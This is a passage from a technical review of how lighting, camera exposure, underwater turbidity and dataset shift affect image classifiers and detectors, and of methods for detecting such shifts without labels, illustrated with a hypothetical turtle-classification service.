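The oldest of the five methods uses confidence, the classifier's score for its top label. It separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly than ViM, a newer method that was better at spotting unfamiliar objects. ViM rated many photographs as familiar even at settings where accuracy was close to zero. ViM and ASH, another recent method, were the least effective of the five on ImageNet-ES. Newer detectors were mostly designed to spot new kinds of subject, which may be why they failed to flag familiar subjects in bad light.

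### Printed pictures and more lamps

In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with prints, which, like most photographed animals, reflect light but do not emit it. They printed the 1,000 test images on A4 plastic sheets and photographed them under six lamp settings that differed in brightness and direction. They left out complete darkness because the prints came out black in the photographs. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs.

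The prints were much harder to classify than the screen. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy was 90.7% on the original files but, with auto exposure, 59.8% on the screen and 34.2% on the prints. On the prints, ResNet-50 fell to 17.6% and even the largest DINOv2 model fell to 62.8%. Auto exposure was better than the average manual setting for every model on the prints, but usually worse on the screen. Its poor result in the first study may therefore be partly due to the unusual scene, a bright screen in a dark room.

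The shortest exposures give the most direct evidence on lack of light. A 1/1000-second exposure collects 1/250 of the light of a 1/4-second exposure. From single photographs at the shorter exposure, the small network ResNet-18 recognised 42.5% of the screen images but only 0.6% of the prints, about the same as random guessing among 200 classes. Photographing each print at all nine settings with that shutter speed and keeping the most confident answer raised accuracy only to 2.9%, although three of the nine used the highest sensitivity. Using all 27 settings raised it to 34.6%. Amplifying the signal through higher sensitivity could not replace the missing light, as the photon arithmetic for dark scenes would predict.

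The same study introduced Lens, a system that photographs a scene at several settings and keeps the picture on which the classifier is most confident. Compared with auto exposure, Lens raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 32.1% to 78.6% on the screen and from 17.6% to 43.3% on the prints. Choosing pictures by confidence worked better than choosing them by detector scores. With ResNet-18 on the screen, confidence gave 73.8% accuracy, while four newer scores gave 47.2% to 53.4%.

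Lens needs a subject that stays still, because taking all 27 photographs takes 2.41 seconds. Using only the 18 fastest settings cut the time to 0.16 seconds without reducing EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the screen. On the prints, its accuracy fell from 39.6% to 31.4%, so dropping the slower settings reduces accuracy most where light is scarce. A diver could hardly take 27 exposures of a swimming turtle, and a service that receives finished uploads has no control over the camera.

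Baek and colleagues also tried three methods that adjust a network to unlabeled incoming photographs. On auto-exposure pictures of the screen, the methods lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 39.2% to between 30.7% and 34.2%. On the prints, they raised it from 13.1% to at most 20.0%.

*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to CLIP. With auto exposure, CLIP's accuracy fell from 87.6% on the original files to 49.0% on the screen and 37.7% on the prints. Its accuracy on the prints stayed between 34.9% and 39.4% across the six lamp settings. Most of the loss occurred under all six, and the choice of setting made little difference once the camera could adjust to it.

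Lens, the method Im and colleagues developed, picks the five photographs whose features in the network's early layers most resemble those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, then takes a vote among the most certain predictions. With a tuned version of CLIP, it reached 87.9% accuracy on the screen and 67.3% on the prints. The same tuned model scored 39.5% on auto-exposure pictures of the prints and 64.7% when Lens chose a single photograph, so most of the improvement came from choosing a better exposure. Changing the brightness and colour of auto-exposure pictures in software gave no comparable gain, and lowered accuracy with most of the adaptation methods that Im and colleagues tried.

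All three studies come from one group at Seoul National University and use the same 1,000 test images. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that flat pictures also leave out the shadows and highlights on a solid animal. The evidence that exposure matters is strong, but the exact losses could differ with real objects and other cameras.

### Adding water to the same scene

The underwater experiments simulate the water. Shovo and colleagues took 1,449 indoor scenes with known distances and used a simplified version of the underwater image formula to render each one in ten types of sea water at four ranges. They then compared three foundation models' internal features, but not their labels, for the clean and rendered versions.

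These models pass an image through a series of blocks, each of which transforms the previous block's output. The difference between the two versions grew most at the sixth block in clear water at short range, but at the second block in the murkiest water at long range. This shift to an earlier block followed the type of water much more closely than the distance.

The researchers also restored one colour channel at a time and measured how much the difference shrank. In clear ocean water, restoring red reduced the difference by 0.171 and restoring blue reduced it by 0.031. In the murkiest coastal water, restoring blue reduced it by 0.312 and restoring red by 0.198. Both results match the physics of absorption. A correction that restores only red could therefore help on an ocean reef but leave much of the difference in a silty harbour.

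The first experiment measured features, which can change without changing the label, and it used indoor scenes rather than underwater ones. A second experiment comes closer to classification. It used SUIM, a set of real underwater photographs in which a model must assign every pixel to one of eight classes. Shovo and colleagues added simulated water to the test photographs at a range of distances, then remeasured the model's score, which is the average overlap between the predicted and true areas.

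With DINOv2 left unchanged and only a small output layer trained, adding water to the test photographs lowered the score from 61.4% to 52.1%. Full fine-tuning improved both scores, but the score still fell about 8 points with the added water, from 71.8% to 63.9%, even though the training pictures had included simulated water. The test photographs already had real water in them, so these drops come from water effects added on top of the real ones.

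The block measurements also helped in placing small trainable additions to the network. Spreading the additions evenly over the blocks raised the score on the ordinary test photographs to 68.2%, while concentrating them in the blocks where the water had changed the features most raised it to 70.1%. A version that adjusted the additions to the estimated water conditions reached 70.6%, but this further gain was too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

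### Distorting photographs for underwater detectors

*An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models* (Nabahirwa, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. The researchers trained the detectors on 7,000 underwater photographs of sea urchins, sea cucumbers, scallops and starfish, then applied six changes to 1,000 test photographs. The scores for the strongest version, YOLOv12m, are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a detector finds each animal, places a box around it and names it correctly.

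| Test photographs | What the software did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 0.770 |
| Greenish | Weakened red most, then blue, and added a green haze | 0.759 |
| Bluish | Weakened red most, then green, and added a blue haze | 0.739 |
| Low contrast | Cut brightness and then contrast to 60% | 0.712 |
| "Clean water" | Raised contrast by 20% and sharpened edges | 0.649 |
| Blur | Applied a strong blur | 0.557 |
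| Noise | Varied every pixel and turned 1% of them black or white | 0.192 |

Noise lowered every version's score the most, but the size of the drop is uncertain because another table in the paper lists a score of 0.292 on noisy photographs for the same model. The noise consisted of scattered black and white pixels, which look more like a transmission fault than the grain of a dark photograph. Adding noise to 10% of the training images raised the score on noisy photographs from 0.292 to 0.512 without lowering the score on the originals. Adding it to 66% raised the score on noisy photographs to only 0.451 and lowered the score on the originals by 0.073.

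The sharper, higher-contrast "clean water" pictures lowered the score more than either colour cast, probably because they looked less like the training images. Correcting an image can therefore make it look better to people but harder for the model to classify, as with the exposures in the dark room.

This table does not show that colour casts are harmless. At its strongest, the bluish simulation left about 79% of the red light and 94% of the blue, a weaker cast than 2 metres of the clearest ocean water would give. The detectors had also been trained on underwater photographs, so their training data already included blue and green tints, unlike that of a classifier trained on turtles photographed mostly on beaches.

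The ranking of the other distortions probably applies to classifiers better than the scores do. A detector can lose points by missing a faint animal or drawing an inaccurate bounding box, whereas a classifier always gives a label, so its only possible error is a wrong label.

### From averages to single classes

Most of these results are averages over classes, which can hide large differences between them. When Nabahirwa and colleagues trained YOLOv12m on smaller sets of photographs, one of the detectors scored 0.869 for sea urchins and 0.547 for scallops with no distortion. Their score for each distortion combines all four animals.

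ImageNet-ES and its printed successor are also limited by having only five images per class in each test set. At any one setting, a single changed label moves a class's recall by 20 points. If a class's true recall is 60%, the standard error from five images is about 22 points. Photographing the same five images at more settings does not help much, because the subjects stay the same. In the 2025 study's diagrams, the best camera settings differ from class to class, but with so few images some of that variation could be chance.

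A developer testing whether water makes turtles harder to recognise than other animals needs many subjects per class but only a few conditions. With 100 surface photographs each of turtles, rays and fish, the standard error on a recall of 60% would be about 5 percentage points. The developer could use a program that estimates the distance to each part of the scene to render every photograph in two or three types of water, then make a separate confusion matrix for each type. If the classifier started labelling turtles on a beach as rays as soon as the picture became blue, while their shells were still clear, colour alone would be enough to cause the error.

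## What audits of field photographs found

Experiments can show that murky water or poor light is enough to cause errors, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. To measure that, researchers sort field photographs by image condition and count the errors in each group. Most of these audits test detectors on seabed animals, so their errors include missed animals as well as misidentified ones.

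### Scoring a photograph's condition from its pixels

Underwater photographs rarely come with notes on the water or the light. In *Why Domain Matters*, Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated each photograph's condition from its pixel values. They chose the thresholds with the help of 100 photographs that they had sorted by eye.

Their visibility score is a weighted sum of four measurements, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

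$$V = 0.35\,T + 0.30\,L + 0.20\,R + 0.15\,F$$

- $T$ is the strength of the edges, or how steeply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels.
- $L$ is a standard measure of sharpness (the variance of the Laplacian), which is low in a blurred picture.
- $R$ is contrast, the spread of brightness values over the picture.
- $F$ is the amount of fine detail.

Visibility is low if $V$ is below 0.35 and high if it is above 0.65. The score also depends on what is in the scene. A sharp photograph of bare sand has few edges, so it could count as low visibility even in clear water.

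The researchers measured illumination as the median brightness of the greyscale picture, presumably on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). They classed pictures below 100 as dark and those above 130 as bright. A "dark" picture may therefore be only moderately dim, unlike the nearly black frames in the camera experiments.

The colour score $D$ compares the picture's average red, green and blue values, $r$, $g$ and $b$:

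$$D^2 = (r-g)^2 + (g-b)^2 + (b-r)^2$$

$D$ is 0 when the red, green and blue averages are equal and grows with the colour cast. A picture with $D$ above 0.6 counts as blue if the ratio $b/g$ is above 0.8 and as green if it is below 0.7. All other pictures count as natural. For example, averages of 0.10 for red, 0.55 for green and 0.60 for blue give a $D$ of 0.67 and a ratio of 1.09, so the picture counts as blue.

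### Results by condition

Wille and colleagues combined two public datasets into 12,050 photographs of sea urchins, sea cucumbers, starfish and scallops. They trained YOLO26n, a small recent version of the YOLO detector, on 80% of the photographs and tested it on groups from a separate 10%. They also sorted the photographs by what they showed, such as the number and size of the animals. The table gives mean average precision, which here counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

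| Property | Group | Average precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test photographs | | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| Visibility | High | 0.935 | 0.875 |
| | Low | 0.836 | 0.759 |
| Illumination | Bright | 0.901 | 0.839 |
| | Dark | 0.863 | 0.795 |
| Colour | Blue | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| | Green | 0.859 | 0.794 |
| | Natural | 0.837 | 0.750 |
| Layout | Crowded | 0.873 | 0.813 |
| | Sparse | 0.796 | 0.739 |
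| Animal size | Large | 0.917 | 0.869 |
| | Small | 0.835 | 0.747 |
| Background | Complex | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| | Simple | 0.742 | 0.670 |

Visibility mattered more than brightness, with a gap of about 10 points for visibility and 4 for brightness. The detector had trained on photographs from every group, so these gaps mostly reflect how difficult the photographs were, and only partly how unfamiliar. A classifier trained mostly on clear photographs could show larger gaps.

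Scores were higher on blue photographs than on natural ones, although blue photographs were rare in the training set. The blue cast itself is unlikely to make sea urchins easier to find. Wille and colleagues suggest that it is associated with clear, open water, while green water often contains plankton and other particles. Of the blue photographs, 61% had high visibility, compared with 9% of the whole set, and 60% were bright, compared with 21%.

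A rough calculation shows how much visibility alone could explain. If 9% of all photographs score 0.935 and the average is 0.868, the rest score about 0.861. A group with 61% high-visibility photographs would then score about 0.906. Blue photographs scored 0.927, so clearer water could account for nearly two thirds of their advantage over the average. (Average precision doesn't combine across groups exactly like this, so the figure is only a guide.)

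Some of the largest gaps in the audit depend on very few animals. The test photographs with simple backgrounds contained 48 scallops, and those taken from directly above contained 32, or 2.7% of the animals in that group. Mean average precision gives each of the four species equal weight, so those 32 scallops determined a quarter of the score. The model scored 0.845 on photographs taken from above and 0.902 on front views, but on the other three species it did about as well or slightly better from above. A classifier's balanced accuracy has the same weakness, since it can change by several points by chance when the test set contains only a few turtles.

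### Animals that the annotators missed

An audit compares a model's answers with labels that people made, and people also make more mistakes in bad conditions. Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined this in a larger study, published in July and also called *Why Domain Matters*. They used 4,260 photographs from RUOD, one of the two datasets in the earlier audit. Another team had since published revised labels for these photographs. The original labels marked 34,433 animals of the four species, and the revised labels mark 72,982. The number of marked scallops nearly quadrupled, from 7,406 to 29,052, while the counts for the other species rose by 56% to 71%.

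Each photograph's correction rate was the number of labels added or removed divided by the original number. A photograph with four original labels, eight additions and one removal has a rate of 2.25. The average rate was 2.9 for dark photographs and 1.1 for bright ones. It was 2.3 for photographs with low visibility and 1.2 for those with high visibility. Photographs with natural colours had the lowest rate of the colour groups, at 0.9, compared with 2.0 for green ones.

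Label corrections were more strongly associated with crowded scenes and small animals than with darkness or haze. Wille and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly circular, because they used the revised labels to decide which scenes were crowded. If a photograph had five labels and the revision added ten, the added labels would put it in the crowded group.

Missing labels distort the error counts, because a correct detection of an unlabelled scallop counts as a false detection. The April audit used the original RUOD labels, so some of the errors it counted in poor conditions may have been the annotators'. The equivalent problem for a classifier occurs when a person checking a hazy photograph records the wrong animal. The RUOD revision does not measure how often that happens.

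In July the researchers also repeated the audit with 18,852 photographs, using the revised RUOD labels, three types of detector and five random divisions into training and test photographs. The average gap was 17 points between high and low visibility and 10 points between bright and dark, both larger than in April. All three detectors showed these gaps, so a flaw in one design is unlikely to explain them. The revised labels may have widened the gaps by adding faint animals that detectors tend to miss, but the photographs also differed from those used in April.

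### Whether scallops do badly because they are rare

Scallops usually do worst in this kind of test. *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (Wille, Fischer and Raine, 2025) reviewed eight earlier studies that used DUO, the other dataset in the April audit, and found that scallops had the lowest score in every one. Three of the studies attributed this to the small number of scallops, and the other five gave no reason. That explanation is plausible, since DUO has 50,156 sea urchins and only 1,924 scallops.

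They tested this by separating the two parts of a detector's job, locating animals and naming them. To test locating, they trained one YOLO11n detector per species, so that no detector could confuse one species with another, and then repeated the training with the same number of labelled animals for every species. To test naming, they cropped out each animal and trained a ResNet-18 classifier on the crops, first with all the data and then with equal numbers for every species.

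| Species | Not found, all data | Not found, equal numbers | Misnamed, all data | Misnamed, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea urchin | 12.0% | 48.2% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| Sea cucumber | 23.3% | 43.2% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Starfish | 12.0% | 31.7% | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| Scallop | 76.0% | 76.0% | 8.4% | 3.8% |

Even with equal numbers of each species, the detector missed far more scallops than any other species, so scarcity can't fully explain the locating errors. Wille and colleagues attribute the rest to camouflage, because a small scallop can look like a rock or a spot of scattered light. Equal numbers did remove the scallops' disadvantage in naming, and the classifier then misnamed starfish more often. Scarcity therefore explains the naming errors fairly well.

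The 76% figure also depends on the pictures without scallops in the training set. When the researchers left those out, the detector missed 25.8% of scallops, but 75.6% of its detections were false, up from 35.8%. The equal-numbers test matched the number of animals but not the number of pictures without the target species. Scallops are the rarest species, so their detector probably trained on the most such pictures, which would have made it less likely than the others to report a detection.

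The supplement to *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* shows that scallops do not always score lowest. With equal numbers of each species in DUO, an older detector called SSD scored 0.32 for scallops but only 0.09 for sea cucumbers. On a four-species subset of RUOD, where the species are already nearly equally common, scallops had the lowest score with both detectors. Scallops are generally hard to detect, but the size of their disadvantage varies with the dataset and the model.

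Training on the same number of images for each class lowered the precision of the "scallop" label from 94.3% to 66.4%. Simpler causes explain much of this drop, although Wille and colleagues take it as evidence that scallops are intrinsically hard to recognise. Equalising the classes meant discarding most of the training images. A training set of the same reduced size with the original class proportions gave a precision of 77.6%, so the loss of data alone could account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

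The other cause is that scallops are rare in the test images. They make up 3% of all the animals in DUO. If they make up the same share of the crops and recall is 96.2%, mislabeling only 1.5% of the other animals as scallops lowers precision to 66%. If the four species were equally common, the same error rates would give a precision of about 95%. In the RUOD subset, scallop precision was about 98% in every version of the experiment.

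Training images of other species also affected the "scallop" label. When the researchers kept all the scallop crops but only 30% of the starfish crops, scallop precision fell by 8.2%. Similarly, a service that wants fewer false "turtle" labels may need more underwater photographs of fish.

A classifier that receives whole photographs falls between the two experiments. It draws no boxes, but it still has to distinguish the animal's features from the rest of the frame. If a turtle is small and blends into the reef, the classifier may name the fish beside it because it failed to locate the turtle.

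### Sparse scenes and murky water

Models did better on clearer photographs in the Wille audits, but another study found that water clarity was not the main reason a detector failed at new sites. In *Harmonizing the Deep*, Piccolo, Han and colleagues (2026) combined 28,765 fish photographs from eight sources and labelled every species "fish". They trained a YOLO11m detector twice, each time leaving out one source and testing on it. The turbidity and fish counts in the table are relative scores from 0 to 1.

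| Source left out | Turbidity | Fish per photograph | Recall on familiar sources | Recall on the new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFish (tropical reefs) | 0.95 | 0.16 | 83.5% | 55.2% |
| Luderick (seagrass beds) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 85.0% | 69.8% |

Piccolo and colleagues conclude that sparse scenes caused the collapse on DeepFish. A lone fish gives the detector few surrounding clues to confirm what it is, such as other fish in a school. These two sources alone do not support that conclusion, because DeepFish is also murky. Luderick is even sparser but much clearer, and the detector lost only about half as much recall there.

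The better evidence comes from sorting individual photographs. Recall was lowest in scenes with the fewest fish, and it varied less, and less consistently, with turbidity and blur. Even this comparison is somewhat biased towards scene composition as the explanation. Annotators can count fish fairly exactly, but the turbidity score is estimated from image statistics, and measurement error usually makes an effect look smaller than it is.

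Crowding can also make detection worse. On 629 photographs of densely packed farmed fish from an outside dataset, the same type of detector had a recall of only 31.8%, which Piccolo and colleagues attribute to fish hiding one another. The July audit found the effect of crowding depends on the detector. RT-DETR scored 13 points higher in crowded scenes than in sparse ones, while Faster R-CNN scored 6 points lower, perhaps because it deletes boxes that overlap heavily.

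The loss of recall at a new site depends both on how much a condition lowers recall and on how much more common the condition is there, as it did for the underwater turtles. Murky water can therefore lower recall more than a sparse scene does and still account for less of the loss. Suppose murky water lowers recall by 15 points and a sparse scene lowers it by 8. If the share of murky photographs is 10 percentage points higher at a new site and the share of sparse ones is 60 percentage points higher, murky water lowers the site's recall by 1.5 points and sparse scenes lower it by 4.8. Murky water would be the larger cause at a silty harbour with the usual number of fish.

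Wille and colleagues compared clear and murky photographs from a mix of sources similar to the training data, while Piccolo and colleagues tested photographs from sources absent from the detector's training data. Both found lower scores in scenes with few animals. For a classifier, which gives one label to the whole picture, the number of animals probably matters less than the size of the main animal and its surroundings. The turtle service could therefore record how much of the frame each turtle fills, as well as the colour and haze.

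### Night photographs that scored better than day ones

Darkness seems to help detection in *ShadowWolf*, Dede and Förster's (2025) study of automatic wildlife cameras. They set up cameras in the wolf enclosures of two German wildlife parks and labelled every wolf in 1,140 of the photographs by hand. They then ran a YOLOv5 detector trained on 1,987 images.

| Time | Photographs | Wolves found | Wolves missed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
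|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 806 | 560 | 538 | 0.510 | 0.886 | 0.647 |
| Night | 334 | 286 | 105 | 0.731 | 0.969 | 0.834 |

Dede and Förster attribute the result to the reach of the camera's infrared lamp, about 15 metres. At night, a wolf beyond that range does not appear in the picture, so nobody labels it and it cannot count as a missed detection. By day, the annotators could spot distant wolves, partly by following them from frame to frame, but the detector often could not.

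This could reverse a comparison, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the detector finds 80% of nearby wolves by day and 73% at night, but only 20% of distant wolves by day. If half the wolves in the daytime photographs are distant, daytime recall is 50%. Night photographs show only nearby wolves, so recall at night is 73%, and the detector looks much worse by day even though it finds nearby wolves more often then. Comparing only wolves within 15 metres would test the explanation.

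This result is compatible with the lower scores for dark underwater photographs. The wolf camera lit its subjects with its own lamp, so its night photographs had a different kind of light and showed closer animals, while the seabed audits counted dim pictures as dark at any distance. A photo service could have a similar bias toward close animals if people upload dark pictures only when the animal is near enough to see. Recall on those pictures would then overstate how well the classifier works in the dark.

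### A plankton classifier in daily use

Audits of classifiers proper are less common. In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that sorts pictures from an underwater camera in Greifensee, a Swiss lake. They trained it on most of a set of 29,499 images in 35 classes, which are mostly kinds of plankton but include dirt and unidentifiable objects. It labelled 92% of the held-out test images correctly.

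The researchers then labelled images from ten other days, usually 1,000 per day, chosen at random within limits that avoided large algal blooms. The camera, its position and its depth had not changed, and the ten days fell within a gap in the period that the training images covered. Accuracy on these days was only 77%, so a test set drawn from the same collection as the training images had overstated performance by 15 points.

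The loss varied by class. Recognition of nauplii, the larvae of small crustaceans, hardly changed, but recognition of *Eudiaptomus*, a kind of adult crustacean, got visibly worse. It declined most for the class of unidentifiable objects. On one of the ten days, overall accuracy was high only because most of the images belonged to a class called "filament", which the classifier recognised well. The average F1 over all classes was low that day, although very small classes can also make F1 misleadingly low.

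Chen and colleagues checked whether a new mix of classes could explain the drop. They took each class's recall $r_y$ from the original test and calculated the accuracy to expect if only the class shares had changed:

$$A_{\text{expected}} = \sum_y P_{\text{new}}(y)\, r_y$$

Actual accuracy was consistently lower than this, and the gap was about as large as the whole drop. The class mix had changed, but most of the loss came from changes in how images within each class looked.

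The diving clubs' service can use the same check. At launch, recall was 80% for turtles and, say, 98% for dogs and 95% for fish. If recall had stayed the same, the new class shares of 2% turtles, 70% dogs and 28% fish would give an accuracy of 96.8%. Actual accuracy is 95.9%, so the change in class mix explains about 0.2 points of the fall from 97.0%, and the turtles' changed appearance explains the other 0.9.

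Finding out what had changed in the plankton images was harder. Cropped and blurred images were about as common on the ten days as in the original set, which rules out the two most obvious causes. The researchers then measured 67 features of each image and compared their shifts with the fall in F1. Features of colour, shape, size, blur and orientation all had some connection with it, and none stood out. (Blur can appear on this list although it was no more common overall, because the comparison measures how strongly performance falls for a given amount of shift.)

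Chen and colleagues' best model reached 83% accuracy on the ten days. It was trained on images with altered colours, shapes and sharpness, and it averaged three networks' predictions on rotated copies of each image. The researchers also used those days to choose the model, so they warn that its accuracy on new days could be lower. Most of its remaining errors confused "rotifers", a broad group of tiny animals, with "unknown". Some of these may not be errors, since an image the experts could not identify might show a rotifer.

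Later work suggests that better pretraining has not removed the problem. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Fine-Grained Plankton Recognition* (2025) describes telling similar species apart under dataset shift as still difficult, even for foundation models. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and Xie, 2025) tested 22 methods for flagging plankton images that differ from the training data.

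Errors on single images matter less for some purposes. Rohan, Shayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward AI-Driven Phytoplankton Event Detection from Image Classification*, used 77,271 images from the Gulf of Naples, of which about 26% showed one of eight chosen kinds of plankton. For each sampling session, they compared the classifier's figure for the share of these eight kinds with the experts' figure. The two figures differed by 4.3 percentage points on average and had a correlation of 0.97.

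Errors in opposite directions cancel in such a total, and a mix-up between two of the eight does not affect it. That may be good enough for tracking plankton through the seasons, but a diver whose turtle is labelled as a fish is not helped by an opposite error on someone else's photograph.

### Conditions, places and classes that vary together

Conditions in field photographs usually occur together. The blue seabed photographs were also clear and bright, and nearly all those with simple backgrounds had low visibility. Wille and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the score for one condition includes the effects of everything that tends to occur with it.

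Suppose the turtle service audits 200 underwater photographs of turtles, 100 taken in murky water and 100 in clear water, and finds that recall is 60% for the murky photographs and 85% for the clear ones. Most of the murky photographs come from club A, whose members use old cameras, and most of the clear ones come from club B, so murk may not explain the whole difference.

| Club | Murky water | Clear water |
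|---|---|---|
| A (old cameras) | 52 of 90 correct (58%) | 6 of 10 correct (60%) |
| B (new cameras) | 8 of 10 correct (80%) | 79 of 90 correct (88%) |
| Both | 60 of 100 correct (60%) | 85 of 100 correct (85%) |

Within each club, murky water lowers recall by only 2 to 8 points, so most of the 25-point gap is associated with differences between the clubs. The cameras may be the cause, but the clubs could also differ in how close their members swim to the turtles or which species they meet. Two of the four groups have only ten photographs, too few to measure the effect of the water precisely.

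The class can also be confounded with the water and the camera. If club A dives where there are turtles and few fish, and club B where there are fish and few turtles, low recall for turtles could come from the animal, the water or the camera. If every murky photograph came from club A, sorting the existing photographs would not separate the effect of the water from that of the camera. The developers would need new photographs, for example from members of both clubs who swap cameras and photograph the same turtles on the same dive.

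## Detecting a shift without labels

The audits of field photographs relied on human labels, but a live service receives far more photographs than people can label. Its operator can still compare recent photographs with a reference set from a time when the classifier worked well, using pixels, a network's features, predicted labels or confidence scores. A clear difference means that the photographs have changed, but not necessarily that the classifier now makes more mistakes.

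### Pixel statistics

The easiest method is to measure simple properties of each photograph, such as its average brightness, sharpness and strength of colour cast. The operator records how these measurements usually vary and looks for changes from week to week. If a camera app starts to underexpose its pictures, average brightness will soon fall.

This method would barely detect the increase in the diving clubs' turtles. Suppose that all the fish photographs are underwater, and that there were 2,800 of them both at launch and now. Adding the underwater turtles gives 2,820 underwater photographs out of 10,000 at launch and 2,960 out of 10,000 now. This rise from 28.2% to 29.6% is only about twice the standard error of the difference. The service has always received many blue pictures, and the method cannot distinguish turtles from fish in them because it uses only pixel averages.

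*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate detector for changes in lighting and sensors. It separates each image into a blurred version and the fine detail that the blur removed. A model trained only on normal images then estimates how probable that detail is, given the blurred version. Sensor noise makes the detail improbable even when the subject is familiar. The detector does not use the classifier, so it cannot tell which noise causes classification errors. Viviers and colleagues also warn that resizing alters fine detail, so an operator should compare pictures at the same stage of processing.

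### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test estimates whether a difference between two sets could be due to chance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test starts with one number per photograph, such as brightness, and draws a cumulative curve for each set, which gives the share of photographs at or below each value. It then measures the largest gap between the curves:

$$Z = \max_z \left|F_{\text{reference}}(z) - F_{\text{recent}}(z)\right|$$

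The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same source. If the operator raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05, about 5% of tests on unchanged photographs will give a false alarm.

Photographs contain thousands of pixel values, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of reducing each image to fewer numbers before testing. One was principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of pixels that vary most. Another used the classifier's scores, one per class. They tested each number separately and divided the 0.05 limit by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With ten scores, at least one p-value had to fall below 0.005 to indicate a shift.

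They also trained a second classifier to tell reference images from new ones. If its accuracy on held-out images is above 50%, the two sets differ. The images it most confidently classifies as new give the operator examples of what has changed.

The table shows how often each method detected a simulated shift in two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The ten kinds of shift included faint noise, rotation and the removal of one class.

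| What the test used | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| 32 principal components | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Classifier's scores | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted labels only | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Second classifier (old or new) | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's scores worked best, and a service already has them. Rabanser and colleagues also tried tests that consider all the numbers together, but testing each number separately did about as well, despite the strict correction for multiple tests.

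Detection was much harder when the shift affected few images. With the classifier's scores on 1,000 new images, the detection rate was 84% when the shift affected every image and 54% when it affected a tenth of them. The shift in the diving clubs' case affects far fewer. Of every 10,000 photographs, 140 more now show turtles underwater, replacing 100 of dogs and 40 of turtles out of the water. If the photographs within each group look the same as before, the share of photographs with any given property has changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

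### The mix of predicted labels

Black-box shift detection, which Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced in 2018, needs only the classifier's outputs. In the simplest version, the operator counts how often the classifier predicts each label in the reference and recent sets, then uses a chi-squared test to check whether the counts differ by more than chance. The version that compares full scores did best in the table above. The original theory assumes label shift.

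An example with two classes shows what happens when that assumption is wrong. Turtles and rays are equally common, and the classifier has a recall of 0.9 for each, so half of its labels are "turtle". Dark water then cuts turtle recall to 0.6 but leaves ray recall at 0.9. The share of "turtle" labels falls to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. With 200 recent photographs, this fall is about four standard errors, so the operator will almost certainly notice it.

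The operator might then try to work out the new class mix. If $t$ is the true share of turtles and both recalls are still 0.9, the share of "turtle" labels should be

$$0.9\,t + 0.1\,(1-t) = 0.35$$

The solution is $t = 0.3125$. The correction therefore concludes that turtles are now 31% of the images, although they are still 50%. For 1,600 photographs, the two explanations compare as follows:

| | Turtles | Rays | "Turtle" labels | Accuracy |
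|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the correction assumes | 500 | 1,100 | 450 + 110 = 560 | 90% |
| What happened | 800 | 800 | 480 + 80 = 560 | 75% |

Both give the same number of "turtle" labels, so counting labels can't distinguish them. Using the correction to adjust the classifier would make the problem worse. The usual adjustment multiplies the odds of turtle against ray by the change in their ratio, here 0.3125/0.6875, or about 0.45. A hazy photograph's turtle score would fall from 60% to 41%, and its label would change to "ray".

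The opposite problem occurs in the diving clubs' service, where the label counts hardly change. If error rates within each condition have stayed the same, the launch test would have produced about 7,079 "dog", 2,811 "fish" and 110 "sea turtle" labels. The recent photographs produced 6,988, 2,912 and 100. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.24, which would not trigger an alarm even with 10,000 photographs in each set. The number of turtles doubled while their recall fell by more than half, and these changes nearly cancel in the count of "sea turtle" labels.

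### Confidence scores

A classifier's confidence often falls on unfamiliar pictures, but a single score is weak evidence that a picture is unfamiliar. In *KS(conf)*, Sun and Lampert (2019) tested five ImageNet-trained networks on photographs of ten animals that are not among ImageNet's classes. The confidence scores for familiar and new subjects overlapped so heavily that no rule based on a single image's score could have detected the new animals at a rate more than 20 percentage points above its false alarm rate.

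Their method, KS(conf), tests a batch of images instead:

1. Record the classifier's confidence on a large set of images from normal conditions. This step does not need their true labels.
2. Replace each new confidence score with the share of the recorded scores that lie below it. If nothing has changed, the replacements are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Measure the largest gap between the batch's cumulative curve and the straight line that an even spread would give.
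4. Raise an alarm if the gap exceeds about $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2m)}$, where $m$ is the number of images in the batch and $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate.

With 1,000 images and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.051. Suppose 10% of the recorded photographs had a confidence below a certain value, and 16% of the new ones do. The gap between the two distributions is then at least 0.06, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

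At these settings, KS(conf) detected all ten animals with every network. A simpler test for a fall in average confidence never detected the blue whales, bobcats, seals or sheep. The networks were more confident about bobcats than about ordinary test images, although they had not been trained on any bobcats. An operator who watches only for low confidence could miss a similar case, such as underwater turtles that the classifier confidently labels as fish.

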